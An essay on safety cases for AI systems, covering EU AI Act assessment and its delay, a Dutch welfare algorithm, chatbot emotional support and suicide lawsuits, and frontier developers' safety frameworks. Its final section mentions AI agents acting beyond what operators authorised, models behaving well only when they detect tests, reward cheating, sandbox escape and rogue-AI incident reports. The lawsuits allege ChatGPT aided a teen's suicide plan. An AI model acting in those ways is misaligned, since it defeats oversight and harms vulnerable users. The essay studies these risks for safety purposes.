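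The value of the fundamental rights assessment depends on how seriously the deployer takes it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire for the assessment. Deployers may fill in parts by referring to the data protection assessment they already have. This avoids duplicate work, but some NHS safety cases turned out to be templates with the name changed, and a questionnaire makes it easy for deployers to do the same.

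### Self-assessment and the role of outside bodies

A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. For most of the listed uses, including welfare, the provider does it alone. The provider checks its quality management and technical file against the Act, signs a declaration and registers the system. In the amendments, the European Union confirms that biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are currently the only listed use for which the assessment can involve an outside body. Even then, a provider that fully applies the recognised standards may assess itself.

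Under the EU AI Act, AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment rules. If medical device law requires an outside body to assess a device, that body must also examine the AI. If product law lets manufacturers assess their own products by following standards, they can still do so, but only if they also apply recognised standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements for AI. Outside assessment is therefore most common where the danger is physical and largely absent for software that can wrongly label someone a fraudster.

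National authorities can investigate a system after launch and order its withdrawal. They can also fine companies, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

Compared with a safety case, the Act is strong on listing hazards and on monitoring. It explicitly covers harm to rights, which American model validation leaves out. It does not require independent assessment or approval of a welfare system, so under it the Dutch tax authority could have signed its own declaration and started scoring parents the same day.

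Whether the Act requires a written safety argument is harder to judge. The technical file must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's legal requirements. A provider could show that it had examined its data for bias, kept logs, measured accuracy and trained staff, without arguing that parents entitled to the benefit will keep receiving it. The Act comes closest to requiring a safety argument in its article on risk management, under which the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable. A provider could write up that judgement as a safety case and include it in the file.

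### Standards and certificates

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and "acceptable" remaining risk, without specifying what these mean for a benefits model. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to fill in the detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. A provider may use another method but must then itself show that the method is good enough.

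Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to a joint committee. In 2023 the Commission requested standards by April 2025 on ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025, and the committees then hoped to finish the main set by the end of 2026. The amendments of July 2026 still describe the standards as delayed, and call for further standards to help manufacturers whose products fall under both the Act and product law.

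Standards committees can probably settle how to measure a model's error rate, but they are less suited to deciding how many innocent parents a government may put under suspicion, which is a political and legal question. It would be better for a standard to require the provider to state and defend a limit than for the committee to choose one.

In the meantime, some organisations use a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers an organisation's management system for AI: its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting problems. Before issuing a certificate, an auditor checks that this system exists and works within a stated part of the organisation. The certificate does not state that any particular product is safe or give the legal presumption that a harmonised standard does.

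A certified benefits office could therefore be using a discriminatory model that its internal audits have not yet covered, just as the certified valve in the bath could be jammed.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed a simpler tool for assessing how an organisation manages AI, after finding that many organisations, particularly small ones, struggled with the existing standards and frameworks. *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) reports the results of DSIT's consultation on the tool. Organisations assess themselves with a questionnaire, and DSIT planned to turn their answers into ratings and recommendations. It also raised the possibility of using the tool in public procurement. That would be reasonable for initial screening, but a buyer would still need evidence about the product.

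### The delay to December 2027

The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament said the aim of the delay was to have standards and support measures in place first.

The case for waiting is fairly good. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Without standards, each provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and perhaps redo the work a year later. England's first high-rise landlords had to guess at their regulator's criteria in much the same way. Enforcement would also have suffered, because some countries had not set up the authorities responsible for it. In September 2026 the board of national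 AI officials was still discussing how to run market surveillance and pre-launch assessments, according to Mondaq.

People affected by these systems bear the consequences of the delay. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports AP's warning that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry and that government agencies still widely use ill-considered algorithms that discriminate. In October 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom discussed press reports that AP considered more than 50 of the tax authority's current algorithms illegal. According to the group's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the tax authority thought this was exaggerated because AP's letter only questioned whether the algorithms complied with privacy law.

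The delay can also last much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the old dates, a welfare office launching a risk model in January 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. Now it has until August 2030, more than three and a half years later. A private lender launching a model at the same time has no final deadline. It is unclear when routine retraining, which regularly added and removed indicators in the Dutch model, counts as a significant design change.

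Data protection and equality law apply throughout the delay, as its supporters can point out. But existing law did not prevent the discrimination in the Dutch case, although AP later used data protection law to punish the tax authority for it. AP received its first complaint in April 2017 and published its findings more than three years later, when the model had been running for about seven years.

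A better compromise would have postponed only the duties that depend on technical standards and kept the original date for the rest. A welfare office does not need a European standard to write down whom its model could harm, tell staff why the model selected a case, or explain to parents how to complain. The timetable for guidance is also tight, since the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish advice and a voluntary template for monitoring plans, three months before the duties begin.

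### When a wrong accusation is acceptable

Safety engineers ask whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Applying this test to a benefits model requires two kinds of claim. Some outcomes, such as unlawful discrimination, must never happen, whatever the benefit. A suitable claim for these would be "the model uses neither nationality nor a close substitute for it". Other errors are unavoidable because every method of choosing whom to check will sometimes select an innocent person, so the claim must include their rate.

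An overall rate can hide large differences between groups. In the invented example below, 2% of applications in each group are incorrect, and the model selects half of those. But it also selects 1% of the correct applications in the larger group and 4% in the smaller one.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Incorrect applications selected | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
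| Correct applications selected | 882 | 392 | 1,274 |
| Chance that a correct application is selected | 1% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Share of selected applications that are correct | 49% | 80% | 56% |

It would be accurate to report that the model wrongly selects only 1.3% of correct applications overall, even though a blameless parent in the smaller group would be four times as likely to come under suspicion as one in the larger group.

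Such a gap can arise from how often the office checks each group. Suppose 5% of applications in both groups are incorrect, but staff check 10% of one group and 40% of the other. They will record errors for 0.5% of the first group and 2% of the second. A model trained on data that treat unchecked applications as correct will then rate the second group as four times as risky. To avoid this, the office has to check a random sample of all applications, including those with low scores.

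Equal treatment also has more than one meaning. Let p be the share of a group's applications that are incorrect, d the share of those that the model selects, and v the share of its selections that really are incorrect. The chance that it selects a correct application is then

f = d × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

A risk score might flag half of the incorrect applications in each of two groups, and half of the applications it flags in each group might be incorrect. If 2% of all applications are incorrect in the first group and 4% in the second, the score flags about 1% of correct applications in the first group and 2.1% in the second. Innocent people in the second group are therefore about twice as likely to be flagged, even though the score is equally reliable for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this relationship in 2017. A safety case cannot remove the conflict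 between equal reliability and equal treatment of innocent applicants, but the office can use it to state which kind of equality it chose and why.

Measuring errors by group requires data about groups, and AP had fined the tax office partly for keeping such data. The amended Act now lets both providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but only if other data will not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Deployers are not required to use this permission, so an office can still choose not to test for bias.

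The harm from a wrong selection depends largely on how quickly someone reverses it. If each of the 1,274 checks on correct applications takes two weeks, parents go without timely payments for about 2,500 weeks in total. If each takes six months, the total is about 33,000 weeks, even though the model is the same. After six months, some families will have missed rent or given up a nursery place, and back payments will not undo that.

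A benefits office can limit the harm from a model's mistakes with two rules that do not require anyone to understand the model. It could keep paying until a named official has found a specific error, and it could recover only the amount the parent was not entitled to. Together, these rules would have prevented many of the worst debts in the Netherlands. The office would lose some money to fraud before officials found the errors, and it should estimate how much.

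Appeals help individuals, but they are a poor measure of mistakes. If only one wrongly accused parent in ten appeals, 30 successful appeals imply about 300 wrong accusations. Parents also need to know the reason for an accusation before they can contest it, and under the Dutch model even the employee handling the case did not know why the system had selected it.

### The UK's toolkit for public bodies

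British public bodies have no equivalent of the AI Act. Mondaq notes that British policymakers still prefer practical tools to prescriptive AI laws. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September, is meant as a starting point for teams that build, buy or run AI. It provides a long list of questions for each of nine categories of risk, including fairness, security, and people's ability to contest a decision.

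The toolkit includes many good questions, such as whether any variable could stand in for a protected characteristic, whether the system is fair to people who belong to several protected groups at once, and who has the authority to remedy harm. A Dutch official who had answered the first question honestly in 2013 would have had to think about nationality. Unlike the Act, the toolkit can also be used now. But it has no registration duty of its own, no outside assessor and no regulator who can refuse a system. The limit on risk is the department's own "risk appetite", which its board should ideally approve.

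The scoring method suits office projects better than systems that can wrongly accuse people, because the likelihood score depends on whether the team considers one family or everyone affected. The team rates each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiplies the two. A probability below 5% counts as "rare" and gets a likelihood score of 1. The early estimate of 26,000 wronged Dutch parents is about 4.5% of 583,000 households, so the likelihood of harm to any one family would be scored as rare. But it is almost certain that the model will wrong at least one person, and the likelihood score for that is 5.

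The impact scale is also ambiguous. It rates a cost to citizens of £5,000 to £20,000 as "moderate", or 3, but it is unclear whether this is the cost to each citizen or to all of them together. A wrong demand for £15,000 could therefore score 3 or 15 out of 25, depending on how the team reads the likelihood scale, and more if the team separately rates the damage to fairness or public trust as severe. Departments should score accusations by the number of people expected to face them and the loss to each, and record both figures beside the score.

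The toolkit's examples of risk appetite also need more thought. For fairness, the most permissive level, "eager", accepts a high risk of unfair discrimination where "exceptional benefits could be realised". The UK government tells departments to adapt these examples and, elsewhere in the toolkit, to comply with equality law, which does not allow unlawful discrimination in exchange for efficiency. A department that uses the toolkit for welfare decisions should delete the "eager" level.

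## Chatbots used for emotional support

Unlike the Dutch tax authority's risk model, a general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no single purpose. People use it to check homework and plan meals, and some tell it that they want to die.

Few chatbot developers sell their products as emotional support, and it is a small part of what people use them for. Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude as emotional support in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025). This use seems more common among teenagers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cites a survey in which a third of adolescent users had discussed something important with AI instead of a person.

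### A product without a stated use

A safety case starts from a stated use, which is hard to choose for a general chatbot. If OpenAI stated the use as "answering questions", it could not list all the hazards. If it excluded emotional support, it would need a control to keep distressed people from using the product that way. A line in the terms of service is a poor control because it relies on those people to protect themselves.

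Medical device rules can also miss general chatbots used for emotional support. In the United States, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent largely from the maker's claims. An app that promises to treat depression by conversation is therefore probably a device, while a general chatbot that gives the same replies probably isn't. In England, an NHS clinic that gave patients a chatbot would need a safety case, but patients can use the same chatbot at home even if no one has written one.

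The FDA's requirements give makers a reason to say little about what their chatbots are for. Woebot Health, which built a chatbot to deliver a form of therapy, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting those requirements. General chatbots, which did not have to meet them, stayed available.

### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap.

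ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% meant about 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The same calculation for suicide, with one invented step added, goes like this:

| Quantity | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 800 million | OpenAI |
| Share with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | OpenAI |
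| People in that group each week | 1.2 million | Multiplication |
| Share of them who get a dangerous reply | 1 in 1,000 | Invented |
| People who get a dangerous reply each week | 1,200 | Multiplication |

The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot, and that a system that finds most risky conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose 0.15% is the unadjusted share of users flagged, and the system finds 80% of the people at risk but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. The true share would then be about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. If the system instead flagged nobody wrongly but missed half of those at risk, the true number would be 2.4 million. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer, because OpenAI holds the conversations.

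### Trials of chatbots built for therapy

The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from products designed for mental health treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested one called Therabot. The trial assigned 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks, and put another 104 on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by about 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The widely reported 51% fall in depressive symptoms is the change in the Therabot group alone, so it includes some improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

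Staff also read the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over participants' safety and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. The trial therefore supports a claim about Therabot under staff supervision, and no company could supervise 800 million users in the same way. The trial was also too small to detect rare but serious harms. Even if none of the 106 users had come to serious harm, the formula for clean trials would rule out only a risk above about 2.8%.

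In an earlier trial of Woebot, by Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), 70 students used either the chatbot or an electronic book about depression for two weeks. Depression fell more in the Woebot group. But Woebot followed scripts that its makers had written in advance, so they could check every sentence it might produce, which nobody can do for a large language model.

### How general chatbots answer people at risk

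In October 2025 OpenAI reported test results for an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. An automated grader judged that 91% of its replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide complied with the company's guidelines, up from 77% for the August version. In conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, the rate rose from 27% to 92%.

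OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The selection may also exaggerate the improvement. If the company picked conversations the old model had handled badly, a new model with different weaknesses would score better even if it were no safer overall.

Clinicians from OpenAI's own network also reviewed replies and found 52% fewer undesirable answers about self-harm and suicide from the newer model than from GPT-4o. But they agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. A chatbot can comply almost perfectly with written guidelines that many clinicians would dispute, so a safety case would have to justify both the guidelines and the compliance score.

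Outside researchers have tested smaller samples. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) tested three chatbots on 30 questions about suicide, asking each question 100 times. Thirteen clinicians had ranked the questions by risk. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the highest-risk questions, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on intermediate-risk questions. The questions were asked one at a time, whereas a person in crisis may talk for hours, and OpenAI describes long conversations as particularly challenging.

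In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers who each asked ten chatbots to support two bad ideas. The chatbots supported the idea in 19 of the 60 cases. Florida's complaint reports that 90% of the time they backed a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. That figure means nine of the ten chatbots backed the plan, and it is not a failure rate for ChatGPT in particular.

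Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier also relies on a four-week MIT Media Lab experiment in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies.

### Two deaths and the lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from doing something that might have alerted his family.

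OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse", "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use", and points out that its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide. It also argues that his parents quoted the conversations selectively, and that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and had sought help from people who ignored him. The full conversations are sealed, so the public can't judge either account.

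Whether or not the misuse defence succeeds in court, it would be a bad safety argument. Safety engineers have to plan for misuse they can foresee, and California expects robotaxi companies to cover misuse by passengers in their safety cases. A month before Thubron reported the defence, OpenAI published its estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week. That estimate came out after Adam's death, but it would be hard to call such use unforeseeable now.

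The second case shows how gradually a use can change. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegations that for nearly three years he asked ChatGPT occasional questions about homework, cameras and hiking, then in January began discussing Stoic philosophy with it. They allege that over three months the conversations moved on to nihilism and harmful portrayals of suicide. Twenty-three days before he died, they say, he asked directly about ending his life, and nobody alerted them. If this is accurate, a control that looked only for explicit statements would have missed most of the danger, though it should have caught the direct question.

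No court seems to have decided whether ChatGPT caused either death. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The court's *Order Re* (Superior Court of California, 2026) names the Raines' case among them. By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The Habib suit followed in October, one of three that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced together.

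In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also makes the broader argument that ChatGPT is not a product and so can't be a defective one, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). If courts accept this, families will find it harder to sue under product liability law, which otherwise gives makers a strong reason to look for hazards before release.

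### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, apparently the first such suit by a state (Claims Journal (2026)). The state alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while the free version had no age check, and that parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts. It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week for GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. Several of these allegations are taken from press reports. OpenAI says it has added protections for young users and tools for parents.

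A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would require OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and stop developing any AI model without independent outside safeguards and approval (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models. The request seems to have been undecided in late October, since Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentions it without reporting a ruling.

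The last of those orders would create two of the five elements, an independent assessor and an approval point. But it is badly matched to the harm, because even a model built for mathematical research would need approval. A judge would also have to find an assessor and decide what "safe" means without agreed criteria, as England's high-rise regulator did at first. Requiring approval before OpenAI offers a chatbot to minors would be narrower and easier to assess, because it specifies the users and the setting.

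### State laws and the FDA

Several states passed laws on these chatbots in 2025.

| Law | Main requirement | Element it supports |
|---|---|---|
| California, companion chatbots | A published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and yearly reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Hazards, but mainly one of them; some monitoring |
| New York, AI companions | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, and regular reminders that the companion is not human | Hazards, but mainly the same one |
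| Illinois, AI therapy | No therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may use it for support tasks | Approval, as a ban on one use |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | Disclosure and privacy rules, with a legal defence for suppliers that file a written safety policy | Hazards, monitoring and part of an argument |

California's law best handles chatbots that people use for emotional support but whose developers don't state that purpose. It defines the chatbots it covers by whether they can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, so a developer can't avoid the law simply by leaving emotional support out of its advertising. The Illinois ban applies to services offered as therapy, so it probably doesn't cover a homework helper that a teenager confides in.

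Utah comes closest to asking for a safety case. To use the defence, a supplier must state the chatbot's purpose, identify foreseeable bad outcomes, and test that its replies pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. "No greater risk than therapy" would make a good main claim for a safety case. But suppliers can choose not to seek the defence, and the law covers only chatbots that claim to offer therapy or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it.

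None of the four laws requires an outside body to examine the evidence and approve a chatbot before release. Congress could override them. According to the Hindustan Times, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling his administration to work with Congress on a single "minimally burdensome" national standard.

The FDA could act as an outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval, and could require a stated use, a list of hazards and monitoring after approval. In November 2025 its digital health advisers discussed what evidence it should require for generative AI in mental health, taking as their example a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. The agency had not authorised any such product by then. FDA review would help patients who are prescribed such a chatbot, but it would not cover general chatbots that make no medical claims.

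### Whether the benefit exceeds the harm

OpenAI believes ChatGPT can give people a supportive space to work through their feelings and encourage them to contact friends, family or a professional. The argument is strongest for people who have no one else, because therapy is expensive, waiting lists are long, and a chatbot is available at any hour. If a reply led one in ten of the 1.2 million people to seek human help, that would be 120,000 people a week, and lawsuits would not include these cases.

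The benefit of using a chatbot for emotional support depends on what the person would have done otherwise. An isolated adult may find it much better than having no support, while a teenager who would otherwise have woken a parent may be much worse off.

Counting deaths among users can't settle the matter either. The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so among 800 million people at average risk, about 1,400 would die by suicide each week. Many of them would have used ChatGPT recently even if it had no effect on anyone, and some might have died sooner without it.

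A large randomised trial could provide better evidence. Researchers could offer a general chatbot to half the adults on a waiting list for therapy, give everyone the usual crisis contacts, and compare suicide attempts and hospital admissions over a year. If 5% of the comparison group attempted suicide, the trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. Each group would be about 75 times the size of the group that used Therabot, but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The main practical problem is that people in the comparison group could use a chatbot anyway, which would hide part of any effect.

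OpenAI already introduces new safeguards, and it could also choose at random which users get each one first. With users' consent, outside researchers could then compare the health records of those with and without the safeguard. This would measure the effect of the safeguard rather than of the whole chatbot, but a safety case also needs that evidence to show that the developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonable.

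Both studies should report results separately by age and by whether people had other support. If adults without care benefited and teenagers were harmed, OpenAI could keep offering emotional support to adults and withhold it from teenagers, provided it could tell adults from teenagers.

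## AI developers: safety cases for the models themselves

Much of the AI that hospitals, banks and utilities buy runs on general-purpose models from a few developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These developers work in a young industry with no tradition of safety cases. Whether they should write them became a more urgent question in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at several companies acted beyond what their operators had authorised.

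### From a capability threshold to an acceptable risk

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how a developer could write a safety case for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The developer starts by assuming the model is unsafe. It then defines "safe enough", states the conditions, argues that the model meets the definition, and supplies the evidence. Someone inside or outside the company reviews the case before a board or regulator decides whether to allow the release.

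Since nobody can list every hazard of a general-purpose model, Buhl and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as events that kill tens of thousands of people. In their illustrative case, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A record of safe use could never show that the risk is below that threshold, because by the 3/p rule the record would need to cover about 30 million years.

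Developers therefore use capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability, for example at breaking into computers, above which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The developer has to show that the model is below the threshold and that models below it are safe enough. Buhl and colleagues insist that if company policy sets the threshold, the safety case must justify that policy too, which is easy to forget.

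To show that a model is below the threshold, a developer can argue that it could not cause the harm even if it tried, which is called an "inability argument". Suppose testers ask a model to break into 60 well-defended systems and it fails every time. At 95% confidence, the formula for clean trials rules out only a success rate above about 5%, so a criminal who used the model against 1,000 similar systems might still get into nearly 50. Criminals may also use the model more skilfully than the testers did, or connect it to better tools. Buhl and colleagues allow for this with a safety margin that includes a year of expected improvements in tools and prompting. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer needs a new safety case.

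For a model above the threshold, the developer can base its safety case on safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and sandboxes, which are environments that a model should not be able to leave. If three safeguards each miss 1 dangerous action in 100 and they fail independently, 1 in a million gets past all three. If the same trick defeats all of them, 1 in 100 gets through. The developer therefore has to look for weaknesses that its safeguards share.

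A safety case can also argue that the model would not use its dangerous abilities. This is harder to support, because a model that can recognise tests may behave well only during them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems.

### What developers have promised

Most developers' commitments are in safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set thresholds and the actions to take when a model reaches one. When Buhl and colleagues wrote their paper, 16 companies had promised to publish a framework and four had done so. Some of these policies included something like a safety case. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic planned an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable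 levels. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

One of OpenAI's two overlapping frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework*, commits the company not to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

The second, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy Californian and European law. It covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. It also treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule this out, which rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is close to a safety case, although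 OpenAI describes most of its criteria for the risk of losing control of a model as exploratory.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score.) Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so its immediate demand is weaker than the title suggests.

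OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the technical safeguards. Developers should check their training data, avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether models notice they are being tested. They should also attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor runs with a system that can pause them automatically. The operational practices include inviting dissent beforehand and getting approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the blogger thezvi.

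These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover a model's later use by staff or the public. The blogger thinks following them fully would be a large improvement but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. As with the OCC's framework for banks, a developer could complete every item without showing that the items together are enough.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it had introduced safety cases. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI will show some safety case documents to an outside assessor, but it does not seem to have published a complete safety case.

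OpenAI's internal approval process can stop a release. In September, OpenAI cancelled its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model after it did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests, which measure how closely a model's behavior matches what people want. Those tests seem to have been enough for the decision, so the cancellation provides little evidence about whether safety cases work.

### The York objections

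Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. All three work at the University of York, and Habli was among the researchers who had earlier called the evidence for safety cases weak.

They object mainly that the argument starts too late. AI developers' safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine maker also tests what happens when a bird hits the engine, but people trust the engine largely because of careful decisions throughout its design. If an AI developer's case began earlier, the developer would have to explain its choice of training data, or why it rejected a design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

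Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template in which test results directly support the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The template includes no argument that the tests are sufficient, and the care home's file on its bath has the same gap.

One of their weaker objections is to a proposal that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They object because the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case" was a new name for the safety case, whereas the AI proposal is for a second document setting out the argument that the model is dangerous. This is much closer to the counter-case in Assurance 2.0 and seems a good idea.

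AI researchers have a partial reply to the main objection. Buhl and colleagues used release as their primary example, but noted that a safety case could also inform the decision to start training. OpenAI's September guidelines are about training. Feakins and colleagues would probably still object, because they oppose splitting the argument into separate cases for each stage. A developer also can't copy an engine maker completely, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its training as confidently as engineers can explain why a stronger fan blade survives a bird strike. Tests therefore have to support more of the argument, even in a safety case that starts early.

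Another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thinks safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This is similar to Leveson's concern about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

The International AI Safety Report found in its November 2025 update that adoption of safety cases was limited and their suitability for AI contested. OpenAI has since adopted them, at least formally, but the dispute over suitability continues. Buhl and colleagues accept that the evidence for safety cases is thin, but defend them by arguing that a written argument makes weak points easier to find and that developers can change their tests as models change.

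A safety case also depends on the people who write it. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant and considers culture a bigger problem than missing rules. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that a safe organisation matters more as models become more capable. They are probably right, because more capable models are harder to test.

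### What a hospital, bank or utility can use

A hospital might buy the note-taking tool that recorded the patient's warfarin incorrectly. The tool's supplier built it on a developer's general model. The developer's report may show that the model gives little help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon, but that is not evidence that it records medicines correctly. A model could be below every threshold in OpenAI's framework and still get a medicine wrong in one note out of ten, because no single mistake would kill 50 people.

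The developer's report can still supply part of the evidence:

| Use | What a developer could show | What the supplier or deployer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | How often the model invents facts in general tests | How often it gets medicines wrong in real consultations, and whether doctors notice |
| Bank chatbot | How easily users can talk the model out of its instructions | That it quotes this bank's fees correctly and has no means of waiving them |
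| Utility's outage summaries | How accurately the model summarises long documents | That it includes every power line due for repair, or that staff will spot an omission |

The local evidence can take a long time to gather. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 note in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, someone would have to compare about 3,000 notes with recordings and find no such errors. At ten minutes per note, this would take 500 hours. Few GP surgeries could spare the time, but the supplier could do it once for all its customers. Each surgery could then check a smaller sample to find out whether its own patients or rooms cause unusual problems.

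Developers' reports of bad model behaviour are useful for identifying hazards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI now has a procedure for publishing such reports, but it warns that individual cases do not show how often the behaviour occurs. A utility could add the behaviour to its hazard log, but would have to estimate the frequency for its own use of the model.

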